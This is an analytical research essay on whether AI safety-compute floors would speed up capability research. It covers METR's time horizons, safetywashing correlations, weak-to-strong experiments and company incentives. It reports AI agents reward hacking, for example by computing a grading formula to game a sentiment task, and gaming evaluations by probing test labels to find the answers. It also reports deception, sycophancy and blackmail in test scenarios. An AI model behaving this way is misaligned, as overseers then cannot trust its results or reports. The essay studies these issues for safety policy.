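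Companies also buy tasks on a far larger scale. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and report that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software projects. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Even at $20,000 each, 75 tasks would cost $1.5 million, or 0.15% of $1 billion. An employee of one supplier estimated that customers ask for environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking.

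Evaluators' skills may spill over into capabilities work more than the tasks they create do. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that the best people to create training tasks are those who have created widely used benchmarks. Suppliers also find it hard to produce more tasks without losing quality. If a floor led companies to train many more evaluators, some of those evaluators could later help with this problem.

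METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, written when the evaluator was called ARC Evals, warns that publishing its full methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. Dangerous-capability tests would therefore probably need an exception from the publication rule in the AI Futures Project's floor. Keeping a test private would limit reuse by rivals, but the company that owns it could still use it to train its own models.

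### The dispute over METR

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person with relevant expertise. In *47* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein says the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for the past five or six years and had reached about two hours by September 2025.

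METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, partly because it worries most about AI that rapidly speeds up its own development. Some safety researchers think this focus makes METR's time horizon one of the worst measures for companies to compete on. One evaluator, who had written a task for METR, argues that its graph probably increases the danger from AI by attracting investment. In January 2026, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's trend as the one exponential curve to bet on.

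The same critic compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Semiconductor companies came to treat that trend as a schedule, and each invested enough to keep up. AI companies could do the same with time horizons, even if none of them trained its models on METR's tasks.

However, METR published the graph only in March 2025, so it cannot have caused earlier progress. Rein attributes the trend to companies competing to build better models with growing resources. A METR staff member also argued that companies were already aiming for self-improving AI, while the public did not know this was plausible. If METR's work had mainly attracted investment in that goal, he would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents and to set time horizons as targets in their plans. An employee of a leading company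 said the company cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark.

These replies come from people with an interest in the answer, and the argument from timing doesn't cover progress after March 2025. By the time AXRP published the interview in January 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, more than double Rein's figure from September and much faster growth than the seven-month trend. But developers were also spending far more on reinforcement learning, and METR had only 14 tasks in the range between one and four hours, so this single jump is weak evidence.

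The comparison with Moore's law is also imperfect, because a target of 16-hour tasks gives an AI company much less guidance on what to build than a target component size gives a chip company. The chip company can plan for that size, and its suppliers can prepare the machines for it.

Even a noticeable effect on investment would speed up capabilities only slightly. If the graph increased the leading companies' research compute by 1%, Gan's formula implies that capabilities would advance about 0.5% faster. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the final level would arrive about 1.7 days earlier. This is less than 0.5% of 18 months because research capacity almost triples over the period, and the work saved is at the end, when research is fastest. Barber and Denain estimate OpenAI's research compute at about $19 billion in 2026, so an extra 1% would cost OpenAI alone about $190 million. Much of the venture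 capital that the graph attracts probably goes to smaller companies that don't build frontier models.

METR's measurements could also have a negative spillover if they persuade governments to slow AI development. METR's staff hope policymakers will use the information to reduce risks, while critics doubt that it has reached the public as effectively as it has reached investors. Neither group has measured the net effect on capabilities.

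A compute floor would have little effect on this kind of work. METR did it without one, and Rein recalls that paying people to attempt the main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A floor would matter more for tests that use a lot of compute, such as long runs with many agents, but companies also run those for their own purposes.

### Reliability and reward hacking

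Reliability work aims to make models give fewer false answers, behave more predictably and cheat less. One way it can speed up capability research is by raising sales. If a fix raised industry revenue by 2%, and capability research got 2% more compute as a result, that research would advance about 1% faster by Gan's formula. The effect is smaller if the more reliable model mainly takes customers from rivals, because they then have less to spend on chips.

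Some reliability work also improves training directly. The best example is preventing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended. Yang and colleagues saw this when they asked an agent to build a system that finds the phrase expressing a tweet's mood. Without training any model, the agent wrote code that computed the grading formula and searched the test input for the phrase with the best score. Further training on that reward would only have reinforced this behavior.

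Reward hacking wastes compute as well as being unsafe. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers use about $2,400 of compute per task during reinforcement learning, more than a typical task costs to buy. If reinforcement learning takes half of a company's capability compute, and a tenth of that goes to tasks on which the model learns only to cheat, eliminating the waste would be equivalent to adding about 5% more capability compute and would speed up progress by around 2.5%.

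Capability teams have their own reasons to find fixes for reward hacking, even without a mandate. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have described their efforts to detect and prevent it during training on coding tasks. Yang and colleagues gave their agent partial credit for completing steps such as loading the data, which its program confirmed by printing messages. They had a separate, unchanging copy of the model insert the print commands, because the agent could otherwise have learned to print the messages without doing the work.

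The spillover from additional work on reward hacking is therefore probably much smaller than the value of the fixes. Safety researchers could still make a difference where cheating is rare or hard to notice, since such cheating does little to set back a capability team's work but may lead to serious harm later.

Few studies measure how a fix affects both safety and performance. Prasad and colleagues' method reduced false statements by 58% and left scores on standard tests almost unchanged. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In it, Claude agents searched for training methods that improved scores on public safety benchmarks, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending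 on the problem.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that reduced the trained model's general capabilities, so the study shows that these fixes can avoid an alignment tax, at least on the abilities they measured. It is much weaker evidence about spillovers, because rejecting methods that reduce capabilities does not test whether the remaining methods improve them. A model that scores the same on general tests may still be easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities outside the chosen tests.

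The study suggests another way for reliability work to save time. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure. A company that could rely on such a method could release models sooner and use the saved chips elsewhere. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it is too early to count on either saving.

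### Feedback on work that people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. In one approach, a critic model points out possible errors in another model's answer so that a person can grade it more accurately. In another, models debate each other, and the judge may be able to follow the arguments without being able to solve the problem. A third approach is to train a strong model on the flawed judgements of a weaker supervisor, with the aim of making it outperform that supervisor.

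All of these methods provide feedback that developers could use to train more capable models. Automatic checks have limits even in programming. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that unit tests can confirm that code works but not that it is well designed. A judge that could reliably recognise good design, sound legal advice or a promising research idea would let companies train models to produce them too.

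The possible spillover is therefore larger than for most evaluations. If oversight research received 5% of compute, as interpretability did in the earlier example, and made capabilities advance 4% faster, its χ would be about 0.5, well above Gan's 0.2.

However, companies already want this feedback. They are expanding training from mathematics and code to office work, such as preparing slides and updating customer records. They sometimes use language models to grade the results against written criteria. A capability team that needs a better grader will try to build one whether or not a safety team is working on the same problem. Safety research would give that team a longer head start on problems that customers do not yet have, such as supervising a model that can deceive every available judge.

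### An experiment with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested both training on weak supervision and whether AI agents could do the research. The teacher, a small language model called Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat with about half a billion parameters, stood in for a human supervisor. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has about four billion parameters and stood in for an AI that knows more than its supervisor.

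The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The student could learn from the teacher's predictions, which were often wrong, but not from the correct answers. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (A − A_teacher) / (A_ceiling − A_teacher)

Here A is the student's accuracy, A_teacher is the teacher's, and A_ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student that scored 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

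Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each starting from a different research direction. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days, or 800 hours of work in total, they reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, used a probe to find a pattern in the student's activations that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones. It found this pattern without any correct labels. The student then trained mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agreed. Next, the method tried small random changes to the student and favoured those that made its predictions confident, and consistent when the two answers swapped places. Finally, it combined the predictions of 16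 students.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the methods work in general. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their scores, so they could gradually adapt to the test data. Some also cheated by changing the prediction for a single test example and watching the score to find the correct answer, or by training with many random starting points and keeping the luckiest result. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the human researchers only tuned existing methods and had much less working time.

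To check whether the ideas were useful elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging mathematics and code. The best idea worked on both, but the other failed on code. They then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which answers people found helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the range of random variation.

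The last trial is unusually direct evidence about a spillover. The reward model in RLHF predicts which answer people prefer, so a method that learned to do this well from poor labels could have improved a commercial product, but it produced no measurable improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found the right way to draw out Sonnet's existing knowledge, and they had tried only one simple way of asking. A later attempt could therefore still succeed, but the trial shows that a striking result on small models can be far from a useful capability gain.

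### AI systems that do safety research

The agents may matter more for capabilities than the methods they found. Wen and colleagues gave each agent an isolated computer, tools for training models, a shared forum, code storage and a remote service that scored its work. Only the data, the existing methods and the score were specific to weak supervision. A capability team could replace the score with accuracy on difficult mathematics problems and keep almost everything else. The researchers published their code, as did Chen and colleagues.

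Some of the lessons also transfer, because they don't depend on the research being for safety. The agents made faster progress when each started in a different direction; otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas. In preliminary tests, they also did better without a fixed sequence of steps, since they could run a small experiment before a full one. Wen and colleagues point out that the agents' complete records, including their failures, could be used to train future research agents.

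A leading company would probably have most of this anyway. The agents run on general-purpose models that it already sells, and capability researchers build similar systems themselves. *MLExpert*, for example, combines a supply of Kaggle tasks with software that lets a model plan and run long series of experiments. Safety researchers may therefore produce a useful detail a few weeks earlier without changing when automated research begins. Published code is likely to help smaller developers more, but they have less influence on the frontier.

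Automation also changes how a company could use the compute that a floor sets aside. Wen and colleagues say that they have many more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Human researchers alone might struggle to make good use of a sudden fivefold increase in safety compute, but agents can turn compute into research labour. Twenty percent of Anthropic's compute bill for July to September 2026 would be about $2 billion. At $22 per hour, that would pay for roughly 40,000 agents working around the clock for the quarter. The real number would be much lower, because experiments on frontier models cost far more than those on small ones. A company would still need systems for directing and checking a very large group of research agents, and capability research needs the same systems.

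This is the best reason to expect χ to be higher under a large floor than today's safety work suggests. A company that already runs that many agents for capabilities research would learn little from running more for safety. But if the floor took effect before the company reached that scale, or if safety teams had to work out how to coordinate that many agents, their work could give capabilities research a substantial head start.

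### Why capability research is easier to automate

An AI agent can try thousands of ideas if a computer can score each one. Capability research has many such scores, such as a model's accuracy on a set of problems or the cost of running it. Safety research has fewer, because a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly when its actions have real consequences.

To forecast which fields AI will speed up first, one researcher rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10, partly with the help of AI models. Capability research averaged 6.5 for how easily AI could speed it up, compared with 5.2 for safety research. The gap was wider for quality of feedback, where capability research averaged 7.5 and safety research 3.4. These ratings are rough judgements, and the overall result depends on how much weight each factor gets.

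If the forecast is right, a research agent built by a safety team would be more useful to a capability team, because capability work has clearer measures of success. But capability teams would then also have a stronger reason than safety teams to build such agents first, which would reduce the spillover.

The advantage may shrink. In reply to the forecast, another safety researcher argued that capability research will become harder to measure as models improve, because testing whether a model can do a month of work may itself take a long time. Much safety research can continue with short experiments. The forecaster also rated safety research as less limited by compute than capability research (an average of 8.1 against 4.5), so a large supply of AI labour could help it more.

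Safety researchers can make their work easier to automate by turning vague problems into tasks with scores. Chen and colleagues did this with public benchmarks, and the gains were large. For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers working under the same rules averaged 20%. Unlike Claude, the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of rapid feedback than for who had better ideas.

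Scores are useful only if they measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to check about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even without cheating, automating alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken assessments of whether an AI is safe, because many of the tasks involved are hard to supervise. A capability team will usually discover a similar mistake when the new model performs poorly, but a safety team may not discover it until the model causes harm. A floor that paid for large amounts of automated research could therefore produce capability spillovers more reliably than safety benefits, unless people spent enough time checking the results.

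## Measuring safety progress separately from capability

No published study has measured a capability spillover directly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to separate safety from capability, compared models' test scores and found that about half of the common safety tests it examined largely track how capable a model is. This finding makes it easier to notice when a company presents a more capable model as a safer one, but it does not show whether safety research makes models more capable. Experiments that train the same model with and without a safety method come closer to measuring a spillover, and most have found a loss of capability or little change.

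### A capability score for each model

Safetywashing means presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. It resembles relabelling, but a company can do it without misdescribing any project. The company trains a larger model, the model scores higher on a safety test, and the company reports this as progress on safety. This works only if larger models do better on the test without any additional safety work, which Ren and colleagues set out to check.

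They began with a table of scores on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Each row was a model and each column a test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to make the tests comparable. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, gives each model a single capability score:

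capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Here Bᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test. Among 26 chat models, the component explained 70.8% of the variance, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 on the component, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

For each safety test, Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a developer learns little from a safety test with a similar figure that they could not learn from another capability test. Ren and colleagues call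 correlations below 40% low.

### Results on 2024 models

The correlations ranged from almost 90% to almost −90%. A positive figure means that more capable models scored as safer.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
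| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by language models | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
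| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Developers have used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to test alignment with human preferences. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a company can raise both scores just by training a larger model. MT-Bench rankings had a 79.8% correlation with training compute.

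Knowing what is right seems largely separate from behaving well. More capable models recognised moral considerations better, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. More capable models score worse on biosecurity almost by definition, because they know more biology and the test counts some of that knowledge as unsafe.

Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If p is the share of answers given with confidence c that are correct, the score splits into two parts:

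Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. The first measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. The correlation was 20.1% when they used only the square root of the calibration part.

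### Tests on newer models

The models in Ren and colleagues' study are now old, but later work supports the main finding that some safety tests track capability and others do not. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and grouped the tests by the concept each was supposed to measure. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

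Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can affect how models rank more than its subject does. The rankings from one multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written answers. Some of the high correlations that Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 may therefore reflect format, since they used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and several of their capability tests were also multiple choice.

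Honesty is the clearest case of a safety property that does not improve with scale. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models under pressure contradict what they believe. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) but negatively with honesty (−59.9%). This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to treat accuracy and honesty as separate goals.

Results for AI agents are less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across about 20 models, capability had a correlation of 60% with success at customer-service tasks and −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Expanding the sample to 40 models weakened the second correlation to −16%, although this change could be due to chance. Two safety tests also seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation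 of −64%, but the correlation was close to zero (2%) across 18.

Small samples are a problem for the 2024 study too. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 39% or below -39% about one time in 20. Ren and colleagues' results for ETHICS and biosecurity are far outside that range, but their figures for stereotypes and jailbreaks could easily be due to chance. This calculation also understates how often chance would produce such correlations, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

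Researchers also have no single safety score to compare with the capability score. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses Ren and colleagues' code and data to compare safety tests that do not simply track capability, and finds that, apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them correlate little with one another. Researchers disagree about which tests measure capability, too. Ren and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena as an alignment test, whereas *PropensityBench* (2025) uses ratings from the same leaderboard to measure capability. It reports a correlation of only about 10% between those ratings and models' tendency to act safely.

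### Why a correlation is not a spillover

A high correlation between capability and a safety score suggests that more capable models will score as safer. A spillover is the reverse effect, in which safety work improves capability. Comparing finished models cannot distinguish the two, and Wang and colleagues write of their own comparisons that "None of this is causal". A third factor may also explain both scores. For example, a larger training budget can pay for a stronger model and for more safety training. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so a correlation may partly reflect developers' habits.

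A safety measure can correlate highly with capability even when the work that improves it adds little capability. Truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA, for example, rise with capability, but Prasad and colleagues' method for reducing false statements left a model's results on standard tests almost unchanged. A company could do a lot of such work without making its models much stronger.

Calibration research could produce a substantial capability spillover, even though calibration's correlation with accuracy is only 20%. That low correlation suggests that a larger model is not automatically better calibrated. But if a safety team found a way to make a model's confidence reliable, the company could have the model answer thousands of problems that no program can check, then train it on the answers it is most sure of. This might make the model better at solving such problems.

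A high correlation is still some evidence of a spillover, though weak, because it affects what researchers try. If the easiest way to score well on an oversight test is to make the model better at answering science questions, a team that wants a high score may improve the model's general ability. Ren and colleagues believe this has happened in scalable oversight, where they say many methods are repackaged ways to improve general capability. They did not test those methods, so their claim remains a plausible interpretation of the correlations.

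Correlations are more useful for judging how much safety a project adds. If a problem shrinks as models grow, capability research will probably solve some of it without a floor. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend working on problems that persist or get worse with scale. Following that advice would help a floor produce more safety but would not necessarily reduce spillovers.

### Training with and without a safety method

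A direct experiment starts with two copies of the same model. Researchers train one with a safety method, give the other an equal amount of ordinary training, and compare their capability:

Δ = J₁ − J₀

Here J₁ is the average capability score with the safety method and J₀ is the score without it. A negative Δ is an alignment tax, and a positive Δ is a direct gain in capability. Holding the model constant also removes the problem with the Brier score, since both copies start with the same knowledge. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring a constant model can prevent safetywashing, because researchers tend to drop it once a test becomes popular. An experiment on spillovers still depends on that rule.

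Many studies make a version of this comparison, but they usually look only for losses in capability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on a reasoning model as the fall in its reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or rises. By this definition, a safety method that made a model much better at mathematics would have the same tax as one that changed nothing. *SEDATE* (2026) presents a method that reduces aggressive output by intervening on selected neurons, and likewise uses five capability tests to confirm that the method did not reduce capability.

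Safety training often reduces capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. It also describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that improved safety more also reduced general ability more.

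When safety training makes a model worse at reasoning, the cause may be the training data rather than the added safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary training on three safety datasets made a seven-billion-parameter model safer but worse at reasoning. When the researchers first rewrote the examples to be closer to the model's own style, the model became at least about as safe as with ordinary training and kept its reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has models write their own safety examples and also reports improved safety with little loss of reasoning. An experiment with only one dataset therefore cannot show how a safety method affects capability in general.

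These studies mostly compare a model before and after safety training. This comparison does not show the capability gained when a new method replaces one with a larger alignment tax. It also leaves the extra training as a confounder, since a control model without additional training may differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

Small gains are also hard to detect. Suppose two models each answer about 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a difference of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance, and reliably detecting a one-point gain would take more than 12,000 questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise, but repeated training runs also differ from one another, so researchers would need several runs of each version, which is affordable for a small model but extremely expensive for a frontier model.

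Scores on different tests also need a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. If a method raises a model's score from 70 to 72, and a model without the method would need 10% more training compute to reach 72, the gain is 1.1. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, developers would make up that 10% in about four weeks. If training compute also doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, they would need about two weeks. These times show roughly how much the method speeds up progress, provided that nobody would otherwise have found it.

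Even a perfect experiment comparing two finished models would miss much of the spillover, because it would not measure indirect effects such as the revenue and engineering experience that developers gained from RLHF.

A company could measure more of the spillover by experimenting on its own research process. It could randomly choose half of its safety findings to share with capability teams at once and hold back the rest for three months. Researchers could then compare how often the teams used findings from each group and how much compute those findings saved. This would measure how much sooner capability teams benefit, which is closer to the definition of a spillover than a test score is. The experiment would not measure revenue, and staff who knew about the withheld findings could pass them on informally. The company might also have to exempt urgent safety findings, which would make the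 two groups less comparable.

### Estimating what a finding would add

The AI Futures Project suggests estimating what a company would gain from its safety findings. An auditor could first identify which findings might help with training or research, then have the company test the promising ones on small models, with and without the change. The auditor would use the results to estimate the gain for the company's leading model. The auditor would also need to judge how soon a capability team would have made the same discovery, because the company benefits only from having it earlier.

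The result could be used to estimate χ. Suppose a floor gives safety research 25% of compute and leaves 30% for capability research, and an auditor concludes that the safety findings make capability compute 3% more productive. The findings are then equivalent to 0.9 percentage points of compute, so χ is 0.9/25, or about 0.04. For χ to reach Gan's value of 0.2, the findings would have to make capability compute about 17% more productive. This calculation covers only one period. A useful method keeps saving compute until the date when capability researchers would have found it themselves, so the auditor's guess about that date could matter more than the measured gain.

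Nobody appears to have published an audit of how much capability research depends on safety research. The nearest field-wide equivalent, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, examines the opposite effect. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score 477 safety papers and posts by how much their central results depended on frontier models. Only 2.7% required them. Stronger models helped with another 32.9%, and the remaining 64.4% used weaker models or none. A similar scale could grade capability papers by how much they depend on safety research. The grades would show which safety ideas capability researchers used, but not when they would have found those ideas without the safety research.

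Most safety results do not need frontier models, which also makes an auditor's work harder because a finding on a small model may not apply to a large one. The closest published check of this is Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4.0. An auditor who had relied on their small-model results would have greatly overestimated the finding's value to the company.

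## Whether firms would choose commercially useful safety work

A safety floor sets how much a company must spend on work that qualifies under its rules, but the company still chooses the projects. It has a reason to choose the ones that help it most, such as those that make its models more capable or easier to sell. Capability spillovers under a floor could therefore be larger on average than those from safety research in general. The main counterargument is that companies already do the profitable safety work, so a floor mostly adds less profitable work.

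### A choice among four projects

Steering means choosing the genuine safety projects that bring the company the most commercial or capability benefit. (This is unrelated to steering in interpretability research, which means adjusting a model's internal features.) Suppose a company can choose among four projects that cost the same. The numbers are invented, and the project names only make them easier to follow.

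| Project | Spillover coefficient (χ) | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ways to collect human feedback | 0.6 | 1 |
| Tools that explain failed training runs | 0.4 | 2 |
| Tests for deception | 0.1 | 4 |
| Containing a model that works against its developer | 0 | 5 |

If the floor is enough to fund two projects, a company that wants capability gains picks human feedback and training tools, with an average χ of 0.5 and a total safety value of 3. A regulator would pick deception tests and containment, with an average χ of 0.05 and a total safety value of 9. The company's choice has ten times the spillover and a third of the safety value, even though the company met the floor and reported everything truthfully.

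In Gan's formula, a floor that moves 20 percentage points of compute from capability research to safety slows capabilities by 22.5% if there is no spillover. The slowdown would be 21% if all safety research had the average χ of the research the regulator would choose. It would be 10% with the average χ of the company's choice, so spillovers would remove more than half of the effect. With the company's choice, the floor would speed up capabilities if less than half of the added safety compute came from capability research.

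A larger floor leaves the company less room for steering. If the floor pays for three of the four projects, the company's choice has an average χ of 0.37 and a safety value of 7, while the regulator's has 0.17 and 11. If it pays for all four, the two choices are the same. Steering therefore matters most when the floor is small compared with the supply of qualifying projects. That supply is probably large, since AI agents can now pursue many more research directions than human teams could.

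Companies can also avoid research that might produce unwelcome findings. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that a company may prefer evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. It may also avoid research on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. Such work could encourage new regulation, and a company that knew of a danger is more likely to be found negligent if something goes wrong. These choices make safety research less valuable without making models more capable, so low spillover does not prove that a company has chosen its projects well.

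### Steering, relabelling and existing work

A company can also weaken a floor by relabelling capability research as safety research, which is easy to confuse with steering. If all 20 points are relabelled capability research, the floor has no effect on the company's pace.

The company can also reduce the slowdown by counting work it was already doing, without mislabeling anything or choosing projects for their commercial value. Suppose that a fifth of its capability research, or 10% of all its compute, goes to making products more reliable, and that this work qualifies as safety research. Adding the 5% it already calls safety research brings the total to 15%, so the company needs only another 10 points to reach 25%. If those points come out of capability research, the slowdown is about 11% instead of 22.5%, before counting any spillover from the added work.

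An auditor with full access to a company's records could catch relabelling, but this wouldn't stop steering, because the projects are what the company says they are. Gan models this situation. In the cases with a spillover, safety research advances capabilities even though the regulator observes the compute shares correctly. To prevent a company from counting existing work, the regulator has to know what the company would have done without the floor.

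In practice, the boundary between safety and capability research is blurry. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could misclassify capability compute without explicit deception, because people under pressure to meet a target tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. A team may sincerely believe that a project mixing the two is safety research.

### The argument about additional work

The strongest reply to the worry about steering is that, even without a floor, a company should already be doing any safety project that would benefit it more than capability research using the same compute. The remaining safety work is worth less to the company than capability research, so a floor that requires more safety work moves compute to something less useful to the company.

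The argument can be written as a limit on χ. Let the benefit of a unit of capability research be 1, and let a safety project bring a benefit of χ through better capabilities and r through other things, such as a better reputation. A company that has already funded every project with a benefit above 1 is left with those for which

χ + r ≤ 1, or χ ≤ 1 − r

If reputation and similar benefits are worth 0.3, χ is at most 0.7, because the company would already have funded the project if χ were higher. The largest possible capability spillover is therefore smaller for projects that benefit the company mainly by pleasing regulators or customers.

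This limit does not rule out steering. All four projects in the example have a χ below 1, so a company might decline all of them if there were no floor, yet still prefer human feedback and training tools once it has to choose two. By this argument, a floor should still slow capabilities when all its compute comes from capability research, but the spillover may not be small.

It also suggests that a small floor could have a larger spillover per chip than a big one. Suppose the next safety project a company would fund is almost as useful to it as capability research, and the usefulness of further projects falls steadily to zero as safety's share of compute grows from 5% to 25%. If the benefit consists entirely of capability gains, the work added by a 25% floor has an average χ of 0.5. For a 10% floor, the average is almost 0.9, so spillovers remove nearly 90% of a slowdown that was already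 small. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern holds whenever companies take the most useful projects first.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument about additional work assumes that companies can judge which research will be profitable. The history of RLHF gives reason to doubt this, since in 2017 few people outside safety research expected training on human judgements to be practical. The commercial value of interpretability is just as hard to judge. Delaney and colleagues expect better interpretability to help companies design more useful systems, but say nobody knows which capabilities it will unlock. A floor could therefore fund a project with a χ well above 1 that the company had wrongly passed over.

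However, a company with poor foresight cannot reliably steer toward the projects that will improve its models. If it chose two of the four projects at random, the average χ would be about 0.28, roughly halfway between the company's choice and the regulator's. Steering should therefore work best for projects with quick and predictable benefits, such as making a product more reliable. If a company picks one of the rare projects that change the whole field, it is more likely to have done so by chance.

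People within a company can also have different goals. Delaney and colleagues note that the values of staff and leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than their commercial incentives suggest, but expect profit to matter more as the stakes rise. If safety researchers choose the projects, they may well pick deception tests and containment even when management would prefer something else. But management can still decide which teams get compute.

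Another assumption is that existing work does not already fill the quota. Whether it does depends on the level of the floor and how broadly its rules define safety. Anthropic's estimate that safety takes about 6% of its research compute suggests that a 5% floor would add little there, while a 25% floor would add a great deal. Staffing also suggests that existing safety work is small. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) describes investment in safety roles as looking like "a rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems. That is a rough estimate of people rather than compute, and a broad definition of safety could still include a lot of product work done outside safety teams.

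The argument also leaves out what rivals gain. A company compares a project's cost with its own benefit, but capability progress across the industry includes every company's benefit. Suppose a published safety result is worth 0.5 to the company that produced it and 0.3 to each of three rivals of the same size. The company would rather do capability research worth 1 and keep it secret. A floor that made it do the safety project instead would slow that company, but the industry as a whole would gain 1.4 rather than 1.

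Publication has the opposite effect on the company's incentives. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company did capability research on compute covered by a publication requirement, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The company would then have less reason to choose projects for their capability gains. Any gains that still occurred would spread further, so the spillover could remain substantial.

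### Relabelled research in China

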